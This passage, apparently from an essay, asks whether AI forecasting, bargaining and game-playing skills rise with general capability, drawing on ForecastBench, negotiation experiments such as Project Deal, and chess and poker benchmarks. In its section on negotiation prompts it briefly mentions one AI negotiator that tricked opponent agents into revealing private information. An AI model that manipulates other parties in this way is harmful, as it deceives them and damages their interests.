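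Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended this to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Before the extra training, even benchmarks meant to measure similar skills often ranked the models differently. Afterwards the rankings agreed much more closely, and Zhang and colleagues describe the table of scores as "essentially rank one". In a table of rank one, each score is a number for the model multiplied by a number for the benchmark. If one model scores 20 and 30 on two benchmarks, a model that scores 40 on the first must score 60 on the second.

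This strengthens the case for a single factor, because it suggests that uneven preparation had been hiding how similarly the benchmarks rank models. But it does not establish a deep world, because the single remaining dimension could be the amount of pretraining, which a developer might have spread over many separate skills.

Equal preparation also removes the differences that a supporter of sequencing would want to create. Rankings disagreed beforehand partly because developers had prepared their models for different tasks, so preparation can change one score relative to another. It is less clear how much real skill preparation adds, and a model that has only learned the format of forecasting questions would be of little use to a foreign ministry.

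Equal preparation can also be hard to define. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that the same model can perform differently after fine-tuning on different sets of reasoning problems. Even an official training set may be a poor match for its test. For example, MMLU's training data concentrates on reading comprehension, although the test covers general knowledge.

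### Which benchmarks get built

Factor analysis can find only abilities that differ between the models in the table. The ADeLe Team, who developed an alternative method, point out that an ability nearly all models share, or nearly all lack, will not appear as a factor. Every recent model can write a grammatical English sentence, so grammar explains almost none of the variance, however much other skills depend on it. If no model could yet broker a treaty, that ability would not appear as a factor either.

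The team also complain that the tests are too alike, and that Epoch AI's principal component analysis used mostly reasoning and maths benchmarks. This slightly understates the variety of Epoch AI's benchmarks, but the general complaint is fair. The team's own method starts with 18 capabilities that researchers define in advance, such as attention and knowledge of particular sciences. It rates how much of each capability a question demands and compares this with a model's past performance. In tests on new kinds of task, the method was given pairs of questions, one that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong. It gave the correctly answered question the higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. This is useful for predicting failures, but it doesn't show that the 18 capabilities can improve separately, since defining them separately doesn't make them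 independent.

Benchmark designers also favor tasks that separate current models from each other and from the next generation, because a test that every model passes or every model fails is useless for comparing them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the result as a coevolution between benchmarks and models. A general index such as the ECI partly reflects what designers found worth testing at the time. Epoch AI also suspects a bias in the other direction, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract attention.

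Coordination skills such as forecasting and bargaining are hard to test. A program can mark a maths answer immediately, but a forecast can't be scored until the event happens, and the result of a negotiation depends on who is on the other side. Maths and programming benchmarks are cheaper to run, and they measure skills that developers already sell. In a contingent world, where skills improve together because developers invest in them at the same time, the published correlations would be misleading, because the skills with popular benchmarks would be the same ones developers were paying to improve. Forecasting and bargaining might lag well behind the general trend and would then need deliberate funding. In a deep world, where skills share an underlying cause, they would improve along with everything else, whether or not anyone tested them.

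Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they could not have practised, to see whether the scores still follow general capability. But outsiders rarely know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Forecasting avoids part of this problem because the result of a future event, such as an election, can't be in the training data, even though a developer may well have trained the model on thousands of old forecasting questions.

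## Forecasting benchmarks and general capability

The main factor studies did not include forecasting, so evidence on whether it improves with general capability has to come from forecasting benchmarks. Generally more capable models tend to forecast better, but the evidence is more limited than for science or programming.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a ceasefire will last the month. It scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the ceasefire lasts, and 0.8², or 0.64, if it collapses. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. A benchmark averages the scores over many questions.

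The Brier score rewards forecasters for being honest about their uncertainty. If a certain kind of ceasefire lasts 80% of the time, a forecast of 80% will score 0.16 on average, while a forecast of 100% will score a worse 0.20. No one could average better than 0.16 on such questions. Two forecasters of very different skill can have fairly similar scores because much of each score comes from uncertainty that neither could remove.

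### How ForecastBench works

The best-known test is *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark designed to use only questions about the future. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, runs it and releases new questions every two weeks.

Half of the questions are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In a prediction market, people bet on events, and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated statistics. One example is whether the Philippines will have more riots in a particular 30-day period than its average over the previous year. A forecaster can often answer a dataset question well by looking up how often such things happen,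 while many market questions are about one-off events.

In July 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) answered a sample of 200 questions. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 and the public's had 0.121. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 when its prompt included the crowd's forecast on market questions, and 0.136 when it didn't.

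Later models answer different questions, which may be easier or harder, so FRI now adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, it measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price. For dataset questions, it estimates difficulty from how well all the forecasters did, allowing for how well each does on other questions. Epoch AI links models for the ECI in a similar way. For example, GPT-4.5 answered none of the questions that the superforecasters did, so FRI can compare them only through other models whose questions overlap.

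### Whether stronger models forecast better

Karger and colleagues compared the Brier scores of 17 models with their scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Models that people preferred tended to make smaller forecasting errors (correlation −0.68, p = 0.003). This correlation is about as strong as the typical one between two of Epoch AI's benchmarks from different categories.

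The correlation with training compute was similar, at −0.67, but barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), which suggests that only about nine models had usable compute figures. Karger and colleagues extended the trend line to estimate how much compute a model would need to match superforecasters, but the top of their 95% confidence interval was almost 900 times the bottom.

These results are now outdated, and they were never strong evidence that general ability improves forecasting. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a shared time trend could account for much of the correlation.

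Forecasting has continued to improve since then. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, FRI's October 2025 update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives GPT-4 an adjusted Brier score of 0.131 and GPT-4.5, released nearly two years later, a score of 0.101. The superforecasters' adjusted score was 0.081.

Tournaments for forecasting bots provide similar evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) summarises eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus. Over the first four quarters of its bot tournaments, a bot's performance depended most on whether it used one of the most capable models available. Simple bots that asked such a model for a forecast finished in the top five, and better prompts couldn't bring a weaker model up to the same level. For much of that period, switching to a better general model was probably the most useful thing a bot maker could do.

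There seems to be no published correlation between forecasting scores and the ECI. Epoch AI republishes ForecastBench results but does not report one. Calculating it would require care, because the main ForecastBench leaderboard mixes plain models with elaborate forecasting systems, and many of them see the market price before they answer.

### The market price in the prompt

Seeing the market price makes a large difference to a model's forecasts. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Because markets are accurate, copying them kept GPT-4.5 at the top of the leaderboard for market questions after several newer models had joined.

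FRI runs its own baseline models with and without the market price, and the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared the results in *The Copier Line*. Scores use FRI's Brier Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50. On market questions, the baseline models' median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given.

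A model's score on market questions depends partly on whether it judges correctly that it should keep its forecast close to the market price. That judgment may well be a sign of general ability, but it isn't much use to a foreign ministry asking about a crisis that has no market.

FRI's separate leaderboard for models without prices or other aids is more informative here. Bastani and colleagues found that the best models' Brier scores on that leaderboard's market questions were improving by 0.036 a year, compared with 0.015 on the leaderboard where models are given prices. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a self-published preprint, claims that two years of scaling have not increased the information models add beyond the price. The two findings are compatible, since a model's forecasts can get closer to the market's accuracy without containing any information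 that the price lacks.

### Parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Tests for a difference in accuracy from the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. The data are therefore consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it. FRI says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

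The same announcement reported that Cassi's system was the first AI system to pass the superforecasters on market questions. On 10 August it scored 76.6 on the Brier Index for these questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters.

*What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (Good Judgment, 2026) reports that in April the superforecasters led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8. The superforecasters' score later fell, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus explains that the index depends on the average difficulty of all the questions on the leaderboard, and the questions had become harder. This lowered the AI scores too, so the best AI system must have improved by more than the 0.8 points its score rose between the two dates.

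Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that FRI was comparing new AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in July 2024. The complaint is reasonable, and FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone, without the discussion that usually makes them more accurate. This is only partly right, because they could see and discuss each other's forecasts for roughly the second half of the nine-day exercise.

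Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons up to mid-2025, and as of May 2026 they still led individual models on its ongoing leaderboard.

Most of the top systems on ForecastBench are specialised ones that add searches and other steps to general models. The blog Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them. If so, specialisation gives a lead, but general models soon reach any given level of performance that the specialised systems have reached.

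### Small differences in Prophet Arena

General ability at first seems to matter much less on another benchmark, Prophet Arena. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) used it to test 23 models on 1,367 events from a prediction market. Brier scores ranged only from about 0.18 to 0.22. GPT-5 scored 0.184, the market price scored 0.187 and Llama 4 Scout, a much weaker open model, scored 0.219.

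The gap looks bigger when measured from 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. GPT-5 improved on that by 0.066 and Llama 4 Scout by 0.031, less than half as much. The design also helps keep the scores close together. Every model received the same news and market prices, so a better model gained nothing from being better at finding evidence, and a weak one could use the price as a guide. About three quarters of the events were sports fixtures, whose results may depend largely on chance.

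The five models that Yang and colleagues highlight rank in roughly the order one would expect from general benchmarks, although most of the differences between neighbouring models are within the margin of error. The order also depends on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4 came third on the Brier score but first on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

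Several leading models beat the market when forecasting far in advance, which is more encouraging for early warning. The market overtook them as the event approached and news came in.

### Ranking start-ups

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft paper on business forecasting, offers a more direct comparison with general benchmarks. The researchers chose 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website. Each model read anonymous summaries of two projects at a time and predicted which would raise more. Each model's 870 comparisons produced a complete ranking, which the researchers later checked against the money raised.

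Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the real one. Three investors with business-school training managed between 0.04 and 0.45.

Across 19 models, scores on Humanity's Last Exam explained 32% of the variation in forecasting accuracy, compared with 9% for LiveCodeBench and 4% for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Csaszar and colleagues conclude that foresight depends more on deep reasoning across subjects than on knowing facts or following procedures.

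This pattern is odd if one general factor is responsible. LiveCodeBench had a much higher loading than Humanity's Last Exam in the study by Haznitrama and colleagues, so it should have been the better predictor. Some individual results are also odd. Claude models ranked near the bottom despite doing well on most common benchmarks, and the smallest Gemma 3 model beat the largest.

But 19 models are too few to tell the benchmarks apart. The 32% corresponds to a correlation of 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.81. For LiveCodeBench the correlation is 0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.67. The accuracy figures are also noisy, since each rests on only 30 projects. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the exercise with 26 new projects, the models' rankings in the two rounds correlated at only 0.54. The study provides some evidence that more capable models forecast better,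 but its evidence about which capabilities matter is very weak.

### Conditional questions

Governments often need to know what would happen if they did something. A conditional forecast might give the chance that a border stays peaceful if two countries sign a treaty. Suppose there is a 40% chance that they sign, and a 30% chance that they sign and the border stays peaceful. The conditional chance is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%.

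The 2024 version of ForecastBench tested a closely related skill by asking for the probabilities of two events in combination. The best model scored 0.130 when these questions were included, against an estimated 0.076 for superforecasters. The gap of 0.054 was about twice the gap on single questions. This gap probably understated the humans' advantage, because Karger and colleagues had to estimate the human forecasts by treating the two events as unrelated.

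Models also did significantly worse on conditional questions themselves than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them about a year before the parity result, according to Astral Codex Ten. This account is second-hand and concerns older models. The FRI experts who spoke to the blog thought current models were still worse than top superforecasters, and expected gradual improvement as models became more capable. Conditional forecasting may therefore also improve with general capability, but reach a useful level later than the leaderboards imply.

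Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a government about what to do. If countries that sign a treaty already want peace, their border would probably have stayed quiet without it. Nobody can rerun history without the treaty to find out. FRI's researchers are trying to address this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and compare the outcomes.

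Other useful kinds of forecast are also largely untested. ForecastBench asks only yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't test whether a model can predict how many refugees a war will produce. Its 2024 comparison with humans covered forecasts for the next 7 to 180 days, while a treaty may need to last for decades. Forecasters may be particularly bad at predicting progress in AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, which weakens the case for relying on forecasting systems to warn of dangerous AI.

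## Bargaining experiments between language models

Bargaining, the other main coordination skill, is harder to score than forecasting because a good result for one side may be bad for the other. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which general-purpose language models negotiate prices or contracts with each other. More capable models usually do better, but how much better depends on what the researchers measure.

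### Creating value, claiming it and avoiding losses

Suppose a landlord would accept as little as $10,000 for a year's lease, and a tenant would pay up to $11,000. The $1,000 gap is the surplus, the total gain they can share by making a deal. The flat also contains furniture that the landlord could sell for $200 and the tenant values at $800. If the lease includes the furniture, the landlord's minimum rises to $10,200 and the tenant's maximum to $11,800, so the surplus grows to $1,600.

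Including the furniture creates $600 of value. The rent determines how the two sides split the surplus. At $11,000, each gains $800, while at $11,600 the landlord gains $1,400 and the tenant only $200. At $12,000, the tenant loses $200 and should have rejected the deal.

Delay can also shrink the surplus. If each extra round of haggling reduces both sides' gains by 10%, a deal in the third round is worth $1,600 × 0.9 × 0.9, or $1,296.

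MacAskill hopes AI will find treaties that benefit every party, which mostly requires creating value and avoiding losing deals. A model that is good only at claiming value helps its owner at the other side's expense, so a country might reasonably see a rival's negotiating model as a threat.

### A supply contract with a known best answer

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measured all of these outcomes in a simulated supply deal. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate the number of units and the total payment. Average demand is either 40 or 80 units, and only the buyer knows which.

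The order size determines how much surplus the deal creates, and the payment only divides it. When average demand is 80, an order of 80 units produces an expected surplus of about $2,160, while an order of 60 produces about $1,790. The models take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Their prompts contain the rules, the profit formulas, and an instruction to reject any deal on which they expect to lose money.

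Liang and Xu chose a flagship model, a mid-tier model and an older baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment, each of the nine models negotiated with a copy of itself 240 times. Other experiments paired different models or changed the rules, bringing the total to 9,840 negotiations.

Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each side does as well as it can given its beliefs about the other and revises those beliefs logically after each offer. Players who followed it would reach a deal in 1.25 rounds on average and lose almost none of the possible surplus.

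| Type of model | Share of possible surplus | Loss-making deals | Average rounds | Share after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.0% | 19.2% | 2.75 | 65.4% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 0.6% | 2.93 | 68.0% |
| Flagship | 98.9% | 0.0% | 3.25 | 65.3% |

The better models created more value and made far fewer losing deals, but most of the improvement comes from the gap between two older models and the other seven. The older two, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, are the only ones that don't reason at length before answering, and their loss-making rates were 36.2% and 20.0%. Google's baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, does reason, and its rate was 2.9%. The two older models captured 87.2% of the possible surplus on average, compared with 97.8% for the other seven. Gemini 2.5 Flash (98.7%) did slightly better than OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.2 (98.2%).

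This looks more like a threshold that newer models have passed than a steady relationship between capability and bargaining. The flagship models were also so close to 100% that the experiment can't show how much better a more capable model would do in a harder negotiation.

Liang and Xu attribute 66% of the explained variation in efficiency (the share of possible surplus that a deal captures) to capability. But their design explains only 7% of the total variation among deals that were profitable for both sides, so capability accounts for less than 5% of the total.

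The flagships' advantage disappeared once delay reduced profits, because they spent more rounds making and rejecting proposals. Liang and Xu deliberately set a harsh penalty, between 10% and 60% of a side's profit for each extra round. They treat it as a stress test, since a round between two models takes only seconds. Delay would matter more if a minister had to approve every offer.

### Who gets the larger share

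On claiming value, Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider predicts how the buyer and seller split the surplus more reliably than the model's capability does. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's.

A model's share of the surplus against its own copy is a poor measure of its skill. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, took 91% as the buyer against itself, and therefore only 9% as the seller. Matches between different companies' flagships are more informative, and they suggest that something besides general capability affects the results. Qwen3-Max got 61% of the surplus when buying from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 got 43%. But when selling to Gemini, Qwen3-Max kept only 21% and GPT-5.2 kept 46%. If one general bargaining ability explained the results, the same model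 should have done better in both roles.

It is harder to say whether the provider matters more than overall capability, because Liang and Xu don't place the nine models on a common capability scale. A "flagship" is only the top model in its own company's range, so Qwen3-Max, which did poorly in the seller role, may also have been a weaker model in general.

When both models came from the same company, the stronger one had a clear advantage. GPT-5.2 got 65% of the surplus as a seller and 52% as a buyer against the smaller GPT-5-mini. It held out for longer when selling and earned an average of $931, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini in the same role. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that capability can help a model get more of the surplus when the two sides have similar habits.

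Patience had a larger effect than either capability or provider. Both models had information about how much each side would lose from delay, and the less patient side usually accepted a worse deal. In the main experiment, the buyer's share was 40% when the buyer was much less patient and 71% when the seller was. The equilibrium shares would have been about 13% and 91%, so the models settled much closer to an even split than theory predicts.

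### Opus and Haiku in a market with real goods

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold the personal belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents, each with a budget of $100, then negotiated for a week without consulting the employees.

Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods, but only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs, including the real one, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. This random assignment makes the experiment unusually good evidence that a more capable model causes better results for the person it represents.

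For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller (p = 0.030) and paid $2.45 less as a buyer (p = 0.015). The median price was only $12, so the differences are substantial. In one case, the same two people traded the same broken bicycle for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. Anthropic points out that the estimates may be slightly too high because it randomised the agents but not the deals, and Opus may have found better opportunities.

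These price differences measure how much value each side claimed, since every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Opus may have created value by finding trades that Haiku missed, or it may just as easily have won trades that would otherwise have gone to Haiku. The real run, with Opus on every side, produced 186 deals, while the other three runs averaged 199, so there is no obvious sign that more capable agents made the whole market more active.

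Participants rated the deals almost identically for fairness, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Anthropic showed them the results of all four runs but did not tell them which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split is consistent with chance, though 28 people are too few to rule out a modest preference. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a government with a weaker AI negotiator might not realise that it was getting worse terms.

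### Two studies that seem to disagree

Two smaller studies disagree about whether better models are better negotiators. Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, found that models with higher scores on ordinary benchmarks generally bargained better. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, concluded that better models are no better at negotiating.

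Jeon and colleagues had six models play 1,737 rounds of a buying and selling game. The item cost the seller 40 units of a made-up currency and was worth 60 to the buyer. A price above 50 counted as a win for the seller and a price below 50 as a win for the buyer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 68% of its games as a seller and 66% as a buyer. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the weakest model on general benchmarks, won 5% as a seller and 42% as a buyer. But GPT-4 Turbo won only 8% of its games as a seller, despite fairly good benchmark scores.

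The study doesn't report a correlation between benchmark scores and bargaining results, but a rough one can be calculated from its published figures. Across the five models with an MMLU score, the correlation between that score and the win rate as a seller is about 0.73. For HumanEval, a programming benchmark, it is about 0.33, again across five models. Neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

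Counting wins also doesn't show whether a model made a losing deal. Gemini 1.5 Flash sold at an average price of 40.07, apparently just above cost. Since some of its sales were at 50 or more, the rest must have averaged less than 40. Its low average therefore came partly from a failure to refuse losing deals, rather than from weak bargaining alone. Liang and Xu found the same problem in their oldest models.

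Shah and colleagues had each of four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house with a copy of itself 100 times. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. In earlier negotiations, people had typically settled in the middle, at $230,000. The models' median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500, and the smallest, GPT-4.1-nano, came closest to the human result.

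But every price in this range creates the same $10,000 of surplus, so the study can't show whether better models create more value. It also can't show whether better models would claim more from weaker opponents, because each model faced only itself. A price of $225,000, for example, is a terrible result for the model as seller and a perfect one for the same model as buyer. Shah and colleagues also treat closeness to human behaviour as a sign of skill. They tested only four small models, which is a poor sample for judging the effect of capability.

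The prompts may also have influenced the prices. In later scenarios that gave one side a stronger position, the published instructions told the buyer that its target price was $225,000, so a buyer that kept offering this amount may just have been following instructions. These scenarios do provide better evidence of inflexibility, because GPT-4o-mini, with details of the house in its prompt, settled at a median of $225,000 in all six, whether the seller was desperate or had many other interested buyers.

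Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, show that both conclusions can be partly right, because a model can earn more than others without following bargaining theory. They tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in three bargaining games. Even the strongest models had different bargaining habits, and their opening offers largely determined the final price. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played itself, the correlation between opening and final prices was 0.91. Yet it tended to earn more than its opponents as both a buyer and a seller, while GPT-4.1 mini captured little surplus in either role.

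### How much the instructions matter

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for AI negotiators. Every negotiator ran on GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their prompts. Each one negotiated with all the others over the sale of a chair, a property rental and a job offer. The 2025 paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, and Liang and Xu cite a 2026 version with 182,812.

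Another model, GPT-4.5, rated how much each prompt emphasised warmth, such as friendliness and empathy. In the rental and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, warmer negotiators created more value and earned more for themselves, mainly because they reached agreement more often. In negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer negotiators earned less and did not create significantly more value. Dominant negotiators claimed more when they reached a deal.

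This helps explain why friendliness looks so damaging in the experiment by Jeon and colleagues, who gave their models personalities. Competitive sellers won 65% of games, while altruistic sellers won 15%. The game had a fixed surplus and rewarded only a better price, so a generous model could do little except concede on price.

Vaccaro and colleagues' results may not apply to better models, since they used GPT-4o-mini, which made the most losing deals in Liang and Xu's experiment. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so those who wrote warm ones may have written better instructions in other ways. According to MIT Sloan, one entry did well partly by tricking its opponents into revealing private information. A government could hardly rely on a negotiator that can be tricked so easily into revealing its bottom line.

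In Project Deal, by contrast, aggressive instructions made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. The employees' instructions may have been milder than the artificial personalities used in the laboratory, and an agent facing an aggressive opponent could look for somebody else to trade with. The sample was also so small that a modest effect could have gone undetected.

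In some settings, a better prompt can improve a model's bargaining without any change to the model. This helps with sequencing because a government could improve its AI negotiators without waiting for more capable AI. But a prompt that makes a model claim a larger share won't necessarily help two governments find a better agreement.

### From prices to treaties

Treaty negotiations resemble these experiments in some ways. Countries can often gain by trading concessions, such as accepting stricter inspections in return for a later deadline. They also have private information, such as how many missiles they own. In Liang and Xu's game, buyers with high demand sometimes pretended it was low to get a better price, and buyers whose demand really was low tried to prove it. The models identified the incentive to bluff, but they didn't adjust their bluffing to the cost of delay as the equilibrium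 requires.

Many treaties also have more than two parties, and there is little evidence about how models handle this. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 216 people in bargaining games with several players. Groups of people and groups of models achieved similar total surpluses, although the models made more cautious and generous offers. Statistical programs designed for the game claimed the most, using aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tried to test fair division among three parties, but only 4.2% of the trials succeeded and the results were unusable.

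The larger difference from diplomacy is that, in most of these experiments, researchers tell each model exactly what an agreement is worth. Governments have no formula for the value of a disputed border or a right to inspect a laboratory, and a government's ministries may disagree about it. An AI negotiator would first have to find out what its side wanted. Project Deal comes closest to testing this, because Claude had to learn people's preferences from interviews of less than ten minutes. The agents did reasonably well, but one bought its owner the same snowboard he already had.

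The experiments also end as soon as both sides accept a deal. A treaty has to survive changes of government and opportunities to cheat, so its value depends heavily on whether each side can check what the other is doing. None of these studies tests whether a model can design an agreement that the parties will keep. In Liang and Xu's game, both sides get nothing if they don't agree, whereas failed peace talks might leave one country content with the status quo and the other preparing for war.

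## Strategic games and crisis simulations

A model may do well in a negotiation because it is skilled or because the other side is weak. Strategic games such as chess and poker largely avoid this problem, because the rules are fixed, the winner is clear, and researchers can choose an opponent of known strength. Models with higher ECI scores tend to play these games better. However, skill at winning is different from willingness to cooperate, which may matter more in a crisis between governments.

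### How Elo ratings work

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A player's expected score against an opponent depends only on the difference between their ratings:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) ÷ 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a 200-point lead raises the stronger player's to about 0.76. The expected score rises with the rating gap along the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, but on a different scale and with an opponent in place of a benchmark.

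After each game, both players' Elo ratings change in proportion to how surprising the result was. If the largest possible change is 20 points, a player with an expected score of 0.76 gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. Like the ECI, Elo assumes that ability has one dimension, so it can't describe three players when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Chess

Kaggle, Google's data science platform, runs Game Arena, a series of contests between AI models. In August 2025 it tested leading models at chess, with at least 40 games between each pair. The models received only text and had no chess software. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* lists OpenAI's o3 at about 1686 on the human rating scale and xAI's Grok 4 at 1395.

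Models with the same general capability score can differ greatly at a particular game. Epoch AI gives o3 and Grok 4 the same ECI, 147.1, yet the ratings imply that o3 would score 84% against Grok 4. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that o3 won the exhibition tournament's final 4–0. A player with an 84% chance of winning each game would win all four about half the time.

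Newer models with higher ECI scores then took the top of the leaderboard. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, February 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro (ECI 153.4) and Gemini 3 Flash (150.7) had the two highest chess ratings, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 generation. Kelly works for Google DeepMind, which announced the ranking and made both models.

Models' chess skill was still modest in absolute terms at about that time. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 new positions, each with a single best move, so a model can't have memorised the answers. No leading model solved as many as 40% of them when the benchmark came out in December 2025. Two strong human players each solved 75% of a slightly harder sample, and a player rated 1700 solved 47%.

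Models have probably improved since then. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a small independent leaderboard, puts Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 2040 on the international scale after 18 games, and the newer Gemini 4 Argon at about 1990 after six. Those are far too few games to rank one model above the other.

A model can also lose a game for reasons other than weak strategy. On the same leaderboard, a model forfeits if it makes an illegal move and then another on its retry. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* separates failures like this from losses in properly completed games. It uses about 38,000 matches from TextArena, a collection of text-based games, covering 57 models and 30 games. Its skill estimates can also be used to predict performance on other tasks, such as maths problems, as one would expect if games draw partly on general capability.

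### Poker

Poker is closer to diplomacy than chess is, because players hide information and can bluff. It is also a much noisier test, since a weak player can win for hours with good cards.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the noise by having every model play 5,000 hands against the same superhuman poker program and using a statistical method that removes much of the luck. This makes those hands about as informative as 50,000 ordinary ones. The results are in big blinds (a standard forced bet) per hundred hands.

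Every model lost, so the question is by how much. The table compares the losses with ECI scores for ten of the models.

| Model | ECI | Big blinds lost per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | 17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | 30.1 ± 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.6 | 22.3 ± 10.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 148.4 | 41.4 ± 12.5 |
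| Grok 4 | 147.1 | 60.0 ± 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146.2 | 39.2 ± 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | about 129 | 64.9 ± 15.0 |
| GPT-4 | 122 to 126 | 136.2 ± 25.6 |

The ECI and poker rankings have a correlation of 0.92. This is partly because the list includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are much older and much worse than the rest. Among the other eight models, released within about nine months of each other, the correlation is 0.83. If those eight are ranked by release date instead of ECI, the correlation with poker results is 0.62. The ECI therefore seems to capture more than release date, although eight models are too few to establish this.

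Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are the most noticeable exceptions. Grok 4 did about as badly as a program that folds whenever it can, which lost 64.6. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than both of the newer Gemini models, despite having a lower ECI. But the margins of error are wide enough that either result could be partly luck.

The results for two smaller models are harder to attribute to luck. GPT-5.4 Mini lost 107.9 and GPT-5.4 Nano lost 189.7, which is worse than GPT-4, although both have ECI scores more than 20 points above GPT-4's. They probably did badly because they had little time to think. Provost and colleagues ran Mini without extended reasoning, and Nano took only about two seconds per hand, while GPT-5.4 took more than seven minutes at its highest reasoning setting. Epoch AI scored versions of the small models that reason at length, so the comparison is unfair to the ones tested here.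 The results also show that a model's strategic skill depends heavily on how it is run.

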